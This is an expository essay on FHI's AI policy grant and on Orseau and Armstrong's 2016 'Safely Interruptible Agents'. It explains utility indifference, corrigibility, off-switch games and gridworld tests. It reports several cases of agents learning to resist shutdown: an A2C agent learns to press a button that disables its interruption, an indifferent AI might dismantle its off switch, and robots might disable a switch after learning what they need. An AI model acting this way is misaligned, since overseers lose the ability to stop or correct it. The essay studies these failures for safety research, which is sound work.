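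One is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and FHI's Stuart Armstrong, on how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. It is a mathematical AI safety paper and proposes no public policy. Armstrong and Orseau thank Alexander Tamas, who funded Armstrong's fellowship, for support. FLI's grant may have helped in some smaller way, and academics often report the same paper to several funders. Still, the paper is weak evidence of what FLI's $1.5 million added, because Armstrong was already working on such problems at FHI before the competition.

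The other is Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb, which Kumar lists as an April 2016 draft accepted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. At the end of that year, the Future of Humanity Institute still called it a working draft, forthcoming in the same journal. It came out in November 2022 as a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the independent successor to FHI's governance programme. In the opening note to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) thanks several people for comments but mentions neither the journal nor FLI's grant. FHI later cited the 2022 report, which suggests that the journal never printed the study. Ord gives no reason for the delay.

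The study was relevant to SAIRC's purpose. Ord, a philosopher at FHI, chose the atomic bomb because scientists in five major powers knew in advance how important it might be and tried to build it at the same time, so he could compare their attempts. He diagrammed the prerequisites, showing which steps every project had to complete and which had alternatives. A country needed the basic scientific ideas, political commitment and a working bomb, but the bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. He then graded the difficulty of each step, using evidence such as how long it took and how many countries failed at it.

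Some of his findings bear on whether secrecy could control a technology. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet, which worked while it was hard to find. News of fission made the idea obvious when it spread in January 1939, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw it within about a week. Szilard asked the others not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team went ahead, and by late April the idea was in the newspapers.

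Other cases concern how much effort a new technology takes. After its leaders committed to building the bomb, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on it in the last three years of the wartime programme as it had in the first three. American, British and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, but small teams made them work after the war, and they were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. A policymaker who assumed that only a vast national project could enrich uranium would have been wrong within a few years.

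Ord warns against treating this history as a forecast, because AI is not a weapon, its developers are not fighting a world war, and companies may play a larger part than governments. His study is useful for the dangers and strategies it identifies, but it is well short of a policy. Most people who might have used it could not read it until 2022.

The rest of SAIRC's report to FLI covers work in progress. Bostrom and Allan Dafoe were writing about what a good outcome from AI would require. An early paper by Ord on arms races suggested that rational competitors might have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race. Anders Sandberg had drafted a research agenda on information hazards, the harm that true information can do when it spreads. Another FHI researcher, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, was studying "warning shots", and Dafoe and Carrick Flynn were setting up a research group on the global politics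 of AI. Brundage came closest of anyone at SAIRC to testing a policy, with a mathematical model of openness in AI that, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, he was turning into a computer simulation by the end of 2016.

This was modest output for the largest award in FLI's programme. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports more than 40 academic publications and 15 workshops from all the grants after a year and a half. SAIRC had about a fifth of the money and reported three publications, one of them a draft, and two workshops. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SAIRC spent part of its first year hiring and its figures come from an earlier stage than the programme's. It also ignores the quality of the papers. The new fellows could have contributed little to papers dated April 2016, so the first year's publications mostly show what FHI's existing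 staff were already working on.

### Policies or foundations

SAIRC was supposed to mainly produce policies that governments and companies could adopt. By 2018, when FLI added an article about the centre to Kumar's page, the centre's main offshoot was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI). Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, told FLI that the team lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". The grant period was then in its last year, and three years had passed since Bostrom promised a comprehensive initiative to formulate and test policy.

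Leung said in defence that the uncertainty was too great. Researchers still had to work out what the problems were, and much of her colleagues' effort went into framing questions that others could study. Dafoe similarly said in a podcast that researchers were still finding out which problems were important and tractable, and how to recruit people to work on them, but he expected a much larger research community within two years.

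This view has considerable merit. Bad advice can be worse than none, especially if a government turns it into law that is hard to reverse. When Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's programme, it worried that more attention to AI risk could lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the research to reduce that danger on balance. Few people had studied AI governance before 2015, and three years is a short time to both create a field and finish its practical work.

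However, FLI had already listed the questions in its call for proposals, and Bostrom had offered policies, rather than asking for money to find out what the questions were. The defence justifies what the researchers did with the grant better than it justifies his proposal, which allowed very little time for laying the foundations.

FHI's dealings with Parliament also suggest that some practical advice could have come sooner, since Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues gave useful near-term advice without first settling how the world should govern superintelligence. In spring 2016 Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the House of Commons science and technology committee on the need for robust and transparent AI systems. That October the committee recommended a standing commission on AI and cited a written submission from a project that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. In January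 2017 the government announced that it intended to create the commission.

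## Safely interruptible agents, the 2016 paper with DeepMind

In 2016 FHI's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau published *Safely interruptible agents*, a mathematical paper on how people could repeatedly stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid or invite the interruptions. Oxford's repository lists the paper as peer reviewed and accepted on 6 May for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which met in Jersey City that June. FHI's members had wanted to show that AI safety could produce results of this kind. Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research", according to Pickles in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*.

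### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that works in a warehouse. It can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes is more important, so the designers give a bigger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it indoors. The designers think of this rescue as separate from the job. The robot has only its rewards to learn from, and half of its trips outside now earn nothing, so it has more reason to stay inside and sort boxes. (The paper's diagram attaches numbers to the story, but they seem to make sorting the better choice even if it never rained, so the example works better in words.)

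A cleaning robot that people stop in a particular room might learn to keep away from that room. An agent with more options might learn to disable what Orseau and Armstrong call "the big red button", a phrase the press soon took up. An agent might also learn to seek interruptions. For example, a robot that people carry indoors whenever it rains might learn to wait for rain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a later set of test environments, states the aim as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

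Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right reward for the task. They ask only whether people's interventions during training will lead the agent to learn bad habits. The control problem in *Superintelligence* is much broader because it includes the possibility that the machine's goal is wrong.

The Future of Humanity Institute gave two more practical examples when it announced the paper. In the first, engineers training a Mars rover on Earth may switch it off and carry it back to the start whenever it goes out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to plan around it. In the second, the owners of an automated delivery vehicle don't fully trust it and would not want it to learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

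Armstrong warned that deleting the interrupted runs from the agent's training data, an obvious remedy, changes the agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways". For example, suppose an operator stops a robot every time it is about to fall off a ledge. If those runs are deleted, the only runs left are ones in which going near the ledge turned out well, so the robot may learn that ledges are safe.

### Armstrong's earlier solution

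Armstrong had been working on a related problem since his FHI report *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). In it, he imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed making the AI value an explosion exactly as much as a failed detonation, so that it would have no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

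He did this by correcting the AI's utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a score. Suppose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether a shutdown signal gets through. For each possible history up to that event, the AI has an average score for the outcomes with shutdown and another for the outcomes without it. The designers then change the score of every shutdown outcome as follows:

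new score = old score − average with shutdown + average without shutdown

If outcomes are worth 2 on average with shutdown and 10 without, the correction adds 8 points to every shutdown outcome. Two equally likely shutdown outcomes that were worth 1 and 3 are now worth 9 and 11, which average 10, the same as without shutdown. The AI still prefers the better of these two outcomes, but it gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely. The designers can apply this correction without understanding what the AI wants. This mattered to Armstrong, who had in mind machines whose goals would be too complicated for people to follow.

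Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) extended the method to changes of goal. When the designers give an agent a new goal, they also give it a one-off compensatory reward equal to what it expected to achieve under the old goal minus what it expects to achieve under the new one. Armstrong proved that the agent would fully pursue the old goal until the change and the new goal afterwards, and would gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

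He also gave two reasons for changing the agent's values rather than its beliefs. The belief that nobody would ever press the button is hard to define in basic terms, and giving a very capable machine a false belief could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the compensatory reward with a robot at a concert. The robot's first job is to give wristbands at the entrance to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns rewards for serving people with wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband to increase its sales. The designers can remove this incentive by adjusting the robot's reward when it moves to the bar, to cancel any gain from the extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only to people it judges old enough.

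An indifferent AI has no reason to protect its off switch, and Armstrong noted that it might dismantle the switch if it needed the raw materials. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote with three MIRI researchers, defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. An indifferent agent can fall short of this standard by letting the mechanism for updating its values decay, or by building other agents that lack the mechanism.

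The timing of the calculation also matters. In one naive version, the designers set the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the agent expects once it has reached the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that such an agent may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong credit the earlier method with removing the bias from a single interruption. They wanted agents that people could interrupt repeatedly, and they dropped the compensatory reward. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy without changing the environment or the rewards, so the agent seems to have decided by itself to do something else for a while.

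MIRI described utility indifference and interruptibility as attempts at different parts of corrigibility. The first is meant for cases where programmers change an agent's goals, and the second for cases where they intervene in its everyday activities.

An interruption scheme has three parts. The *initiation function*, I, takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and gives a number between 0 and 1, which is high when someone or something should interrupt the agent. It could give 1 when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control. The second part, θ, is an upper limit on the probability that an interruption takes effect. This limit is also between 0 and 1 and can change over time. The third part is the *interruption policy*, which the agent follows instead of its own during an interruption. It might make the robot step back from the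 cliff or stop moving.

Let π be the agent's own policy, σ the interruption policy and h the history so far. The agent then takes action a with probability

θ I(h) σ(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Orseau and Armstrong call the rule that turns π into this mixture the *interruption operator*. Suppose the interruption policy is always to stop, θ is 0.8, and a human operator presses the button, so that I(h) = 1. Without the interruption, the robot would drive on with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1. With it, the robot stops with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 and drives on with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

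θ limits the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it, so the designers build θ into the agent. They also decide which signals count, to prevent just anyone from taking over the robot. The scheme doesn't depend on hiding the button from the agent, which may well see the signal because the initiation function uses the agent's own observations.

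In the earlier version of the cleaning robot example, a person sometimes ended the robot's run in the clean room, on the way to the large pile worth 10, so it settled for the small pile worth 5. Under the new scheme, the person instead takes over the robot's next action, for example by making it go back to the left. The run continues, and going right from the clean room still earns 10 whenever the robot does it, so the interruptions change how often the robot goes right without changing the value of doing so.

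### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

Suppose the operator takes over every time the cleaning robot enters the clean room. The robot never goes right from there, so it never discovers the large pile. It therefore estimates that its best move from the clean room is to go back for the small pile, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot goes left from the start, as it did when people ended the run, but this time because it lacks experience.

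For this reason θ has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning, so that the agent sometimes carries on despite the signal. But because an off switch that often fails isn't much use, Orseau and Armstrong also require θ to tend to 1, so that in the long run the agent almost always obeys.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calculates how fast θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption signal, may rise in an environment with a finite number of states. In one safe schedule, on the nth visit to a state, the agent picks a random action with probability 1/√n, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. θ is therefore 0.9 on the 100th visit and 0.99 on the 10,000th.

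To see why this is slow enough, take a state in which the operator always wants to interrupt, and an action that neither the operator nor the agent currently favours. The agent tries this action only if the interruption fails, the agent happens to explore, and it picks that action out of the m it has. The chance of this on the nth visit is

1/√n × 1/√n × 1/m = 1/(mn)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often. If the first two probabilities each shrank as fast as 1/n, the sum would be finite and the agent might eventually stop trying the action altogether.

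The sum has no limit, but it grows very slowly. With two actions to choose from, the agent would try the neglected one only about seven times, on average, in its first million visits to that state. The designers can make the agent more obedient from the start by setting θ to 1 − 0.01/√n, which is 0.99 on the first visit. Orseau and Armstrong's proof still holds, but the agent then tries the neglected action a hundredth as often, so in practice making the off switch work earlier means the agent learns more slowly.

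### What counts as safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by comparing two futures. The agent learns while people interrupt it. At each time t, imagine that the interruptions stop for good. In one future the agent follows its own policy π from then on, and in the other it follows the best possible policy π*. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if the difference in value disappears as time goes on:

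V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history up to time t, including interruptions, and V is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on. For any initiation function and interruption policy, the difference must go to zero with probability 1 for some sequence of values of θ that tends to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average of the difference over all the steps so far go to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare or small.

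The agent should eventually act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. It can meet this standard even if it has information about the interruptions.

The standard also differs from maximising reward under the conditions the agent really faces, including interruptions, which is what most designers would want. Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that an agent that does this is not always safely interruptible.

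The example has two states and two actions, *a* and *b*, with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while *a* gives 1 and takes it to the second state. In the second state, *a* again gives 1 and *b* gives nothing. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the agent to take *b*.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take action *a*. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is

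1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now let θ be at least 0.5. The agent still earns 1 for its first action. In the second state it can expect at most 0.5, because the interruption takes effect at least half the time. Even if it earned 1 at every step after that, the total would be no more than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

The true value is even lower, because people can interrupt the agent again later. If the agent stays in the first state and always takes action *b*, it earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximises its reward under interruption therefore never enters the second state.

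This agent does not meet the definition. If the interruptions stopped, its policy would be worth 1.8, while the best policy would be worth 2. The difference of 0.2 never shrinks, because the agent has settled on avoiding the second state. It avoids interruption because doing so earns more reward, as it did for the warehouse robot, and it doesn't need to want to survive or know what the button is for.

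A safely interruptible agent in the same position would keep taking action *a* and being interrupted. As θ approached 1, its reward would be at most about 1.5, compared with the 1.8 it could have had. Safe interruptibility can therefore reduce an agent's reward, and designers should accept that loss only if they think the rewards earned under interruption are a poor guide to what they want.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

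An agent meets the definition trivially if its designers train it until it has found the best policy, stop the training, and only then add the interruptions, because its policy can no longer change. Orseau and Armstrong care about the harder case of an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" compares learning methods that update their estimates of actions' values step by step. After each action, a method moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The methods differ only in which action's estimate they use for the next state.

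*Q-learning*, the method the cleaning robot used, uses the estimate for the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. *Sarsa* uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. Its name comes from the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

When an operator forces an agent to stop, the agent may be in a state where it values stopping less than its best action. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, *Safe Sarsa*, updates the agent's estimates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

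| Method | Next action used in the update | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Sarsa | The forced stop | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy, in this case the best | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

If the old estimate was 1 and the agent moves it halfway to the target, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa raise it to 1.25, while Sarsa leaves it at 1. Over many visits, the average of Sarsa's targets depends on how often people interrupt. If they interrupt nine times out of ten, and the agent otherwise takes the best action, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05. Sarsa's estimate for the action that led into this state is then about 1.05 instead of 1.5, only because people interrupted so often there.

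In the two-state example, Q-learning's estimates in the first state approach 2 for action *a* and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action *b*. The agent therefore prefers *a*, as it would without interruptions. It learns that the forced action in the second state is poor, but this doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going there. Sarsa learns that action *a* in the first state is worth less than 1.75 and that staying there with action *b* is worth 1.8, so it stays.

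Orseau and Armstrong prove that this pattern holds in general, under certain assumptions. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both meet the stronger version of the definition, while Sarsa fails even the weaker one. Q-learning was already more than twenty years old, so safe interruptibility didn't require a new algorithm. The paper's contribution was to define the property precisely enough to check which algorithms have it, and to show that a small change can give it to one that doesn't.

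Orseau and Armstrong attribute the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to a standard distinction in reinforcement learning. An *off-policy* method, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another, whereas an *on-policy* method, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy the agent is following. If human interruptions are part of that policy, their effects become part of what the on-policy method learns.

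This distinction is a useful first explanation, but it doesn't settle every case. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa. They classify it as on-policy because it learns from actions drawn from the agent's current policy, and they prove that it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. The deciding factor is therefore whether the update uses the forced action.

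The result also connects to Armstrong's earlier work. The post *indifference and compensatory rewards* applies his compensatory reward to a change of policy. The agent should receive the value it expected before the change minus the value it expects after it. During an interruption its reward function stays the same, and an off-policy agent's estimates don't depend on which policy it is following. The two values are therefore equal and the compensation is zero, so in this sense an off-policy agent is already indifferent.

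### An ideal agent

Q-learning needs strong assumptions about the environment, and its table of estimates is far from a superintelligence. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also studied an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. An environment is deterministic if the same history and action always lead to the same result, and computable if a computer program could simulate it. The agent itself is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it.

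The best-known ideal agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. It weighs all computable environments by how well they fit its experience and plans accordingly. AIXI wasn't suitable because it may never explore enough to find the best policy, even without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong instead used an agent that Hutter had designed with Tor Lattimore in 2011. This agent has a numbered list of all possible models of its environment and follows the best policy for the first model that agrees with everything it has seen. Now and then it takes random actions instead, in bursts that grow longer over time.

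Orseau and Armstrong had the agent start its random bursts more often, so that it would still learn enough under frequent interruption. At time t it starts one with a probability of roughly 1/√t, where Lattimore and Hutter had used 1/t. This allows θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), whereas the original rate would have required a slower rise, as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, using natural logarithms, the agent obeys about 93% of the time on the faster schedule and about 62% on the slower one. They also changed the agent to keep to a single policy between bursts, which makes one of the proofs simpler.

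In the proof, the agent only moves down its list of models, and it can never discard the true model, because that model always agrees with what the agent sees. The agent must therefore eventually settle on one model permanently. The random bursts take up a shrinking share of its time, so it spends nearly all its time following the best policy for that final model.

Second, Orseau and Armstrong show that this policy must be good enough. Suppose the final model is false, and its policy is worse than the truly best one by some fixed amount for a lasting share of the time. Then there is always a short sequence of actions that would produce a result the model rules out. The agent will eventually perform such a sequence by accident, during a random burst in which no interruption takes effect. It would then discard the model, so the model could not have been final.

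The agent therefore meets the weaker version of the definition. Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its reward, a worry they trace to Bostrom and to Stephen Omohundro, whose work Bostrom had built on. It does disprove the claim that every sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist, since the ideal agent learns and plans extremely well and, in the long run, doesn't let interruptions spoil its policy. But Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis describes a tendency with exceptions, so one carefully designed exception doesn't refute it, and an agent built without this care could still have good reason to resist interruption.

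### What the proofs assume

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold only if the environment has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. The next state must depend only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier ones. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the decision to interrupt and the interruption policy depend only on the present state, though they say most of the results don't need this. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning steps must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent can still correct any early mistake.

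The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is a considerable restriction, because it rules out permanent mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to take control of a robot whose behaviour could have irreversible consequences, but their assumptions exclude environments in which a robot can break beyond repair. Their result for the ideal agent avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent's policy with the best policy from the same point in the agent's actual history, so a permanent mistake in the past affects both equally.

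The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. If a robot is heading for a cliff, its operator wants the emergency stop to work the first time, but the theory requires the stop to fail occasionally so that the robot can learn what happens when it keeps going. The designers can make these failures as rare as they like, but the agent then takes longer to learn.

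All of the guarantees apply in the limit of infinite time. They imply that interruptions will eventually stop distorting the agent's behaviour, but they don't bound how long this takes, so one safely interruptible agent could recover in an afternoon and another in a million years. Before relying on the property, an engineer would want to measure how quickly a particular agent recovers.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster than on their schedules without losing the guarantees, and whether designers could easily make every learning algorithm safely interruptible. They singled out policy search, which adjusts the policy directly and keeps whatever earns more reward. Unlike Sarsa, it has no separate estimate of the next action that designers could correct. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the work to several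 agents that people can interrupt independently of one another.

Orseau and Armstrong also raised the case of planned interruptions, such as switching a robot off at two o'clock every night for an hour. The owner wants the robot to prepare for the interruption, for example by putting down a heavy box at five to two, but still not to resist it. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again would still be holding the box when it was switched off, and they thought this case might need a completely different solution.

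## Press coverage, objections and later tests of the interruptibility result

Orseau and Armstrong's paper reached far more people than papers with proofs about Q-learning normally do. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, over 100 media articles mentioned it, and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned tweets about it.

Many newspapers described the result as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. *Newsweek* claimed in a headline that the button could save the world, and *Wired* that a "killswitch" could prevent an AI uprising. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and three colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL cite both articles and call the description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". Cutting a robot's power supply is easy, but it is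 much harder to train an agent that people can stop repeatedly without it learning to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong worked on this training problem and assumed that a switch was available.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems describe behavior in the limit of infinite time, but an operator needs to know how a robot will behave this year. The schedules are slow partly because they must work in the worst case. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their own, similar schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Real operators would interrupt less often, so designers could probably make an agent obedient sooner. Even so, the theorems are more useful for ruling methods out, because an agent that uses ordinary Sarsa can keep its bias no matter how long it trains.

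Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), raised a deeper objection. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, complained of "uninformed media coverage" and pointed out that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. A sufficiently intelligent AI could work out in advance that people might switch it off and that it must keep running to reach its goal. It could then act against them before anyone had ever interrupted it. (His summary of the method fits Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards better than the 2016 scheme, but the objection doesn't depend on this.)

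Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's objection, since it plans far ahead and still doesn't resist interruption. It judges each plan as if it will carry out the plan itself, because interruptions are part of its policy, not part of the world it models. But a real machine runs on a computer that people can unplug, and a planner that modelled this computer would discover the danger to its plans. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that the 2016 approach works only if the description of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. The claim about the signals seems too strong, since Orseau and Armstrong allow the agent to observe them, but the claim about the agent is right. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any AI that understands its own situation.

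He also noted that such an AI would have no reason to keep the code that made it interruptible. Armstrong's earlier indifferent agents had the same problem. The 2016 paper can be defended on the grounds that Orseau and Armstrong asked only that an agent neither seek nor avoid interruption, and other people can look after the switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to developers, who should build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning so that it can't tamper with them. This is good engineering for present systems. For a superintelligence, though, the designers would need to prove that the agent couldn't find a way round the protection, and this approach largely assumes it couldn't.

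Orseau and Armstrong themselves doubted whether designers could easily make policy search safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt later studied evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. They found that these methods respond to interruptions differently from both Q-learning and Sarsa. If stopping a robot lowers its total reward, a method that selects policies only by total reward will favour those that avoid the stop.

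As a possible remedy, Riedl and Harrison proposed in *Enter the Matrix* (2017) to move an interrupted agent into a simulation where, as far as it can tell, it keeps working and earning reward. In principle this could also help with policy search, because interruptions would no longer lower the agent's total reward. But the simulation would have to be convincing, and the method gives the agent false beliefs, which Armstrong had warned could be dangerous in a very capable machine.

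### A test in a small grid

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested the theory in practice in 2017. Jan Leike, a former FHI fellow, was the lead author, and Orseau was a co-author. In the off-switch grid, an agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor. On one tile there, the agent has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the run ends, after at most 100 steps. It can prevent this by first detouring to step on a button.

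*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12. Without an interruption they score 42 and 38. An interrupted run scores −100, so the direct route averages

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

An agent that counts the interruptions should therefore go and press the button. Leike and his colleagues wanted it to take the direct route anyway, so their hidden safety score counted only uninterrupted runs.

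They trained two agents that used neural networks, each for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored it and went straight on. These results match the theory and suggest that the difference between the methods persists in neural networks, which the 2016 proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover. But the test used only one tiny grid, and the chance of an interruption taking effect stayed at one half, whereas the theory requires agents to eventually obey almost every interruption.

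The result also depended on a detail of the code. The grid holds the agent in place by replacing its move to the left with a move up. Leike and his colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the actual move up. If it had learned from the move it chose, it would have learned that going left from that tile often leads nowhere. A designer could pick a suitable algorithm and still lose interruptibility through an ordinary programming choice.

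Another grid in the same collection shows a drawback of this kind of indifference. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drinks the whisky because Q-learning values the rest of the route as if the agent will walk straight to the gold. When Leike and his colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the whisky. A method that ignores interruptions may also ignore other obstacles to the agent's plan, including some that its designers would want it to consider.

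### Several agents learning at once

Even if every agent uses Q-learning, interruptions can distort what they learn from one another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which can't overtake. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate despite the small penalty. Adam's car still obeys him perfectly, but he is now afraid to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

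The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and the others may never settle on fixed policies. El Mhamdi and his colleagues therefore defined safe interruptibility by what an agent learns from each step. Interruptions must leave the agents enough exploration and must not affect how an agent updates its estimates, given all the agents' current estimates, the state and the action.

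Q-learning agents meet this definition if they can see one another's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it plays 0 on a tenth of its turns. If interruptions force it to play 1 nine times out of ten, it plays 0 only once in a hundred turns. The first agent's average reward for playing 0 then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the first agent cannot detect that interruptions of the other agent caused the drop.

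El Mhamdi and his colleagues solved this by telling every agent after each step whether any of them had been interrupted, and having them all discard the step if so. Armstrong had warned against deleting interrupted runs, but these agents delete only single steps, and in the model an interruption never depends on where the step leads. The remaining steps therefore give an unbiased sample of what each action does. The paper contains proofs but no experiments and leaves neural networks to later work.

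### Deference from uncertainty

An interruptible agent is supposed to learn nothing from interruptions about the value of its actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposed that a robot treat a press of the off switch as evidence of what people want, which would give it a reason to keep the switch working.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how good a certain action would be for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

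Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a decision from a rational human who knows the action's value, the human allows it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

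People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only if e were below 0.05. In this example the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues accept this for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since the toddler shouldn't be able to switch it off. But a wrongly confident robot would also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

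Making the robot very uncertain doesn't solve this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that such a robot would be too inefficient to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and only then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a well-intentioned agent to resist. For instance, a robot that knows something the human doesn't may expect her to press the button by mistake.

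The greatest difficulty is that the robot must already be trying to do what is best for the human. Hudson calls achieving this a difficult open problem in its own right. The 2016 interruptibility theorems don't require it, because they apply to whatever reward the designers have chosen. Their guarantee is weaker, since an interruptible agent only lacks a reason to resist, while the robot in the game has an incentive to let the human have a say.

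### Research on shutdown in 2025 and 2026

Hudson's own proposal is meant to work for nearly any goal. It first lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without penalty. With the numbers from the off-switch grid, going straight to the goal and refusing shutdown is then worth 42, compared with 38 for making the detour to the button and −29 for going straight and accepting shutdown. The agent no longer has any reason to make the detour, but it would refuse to shut down.

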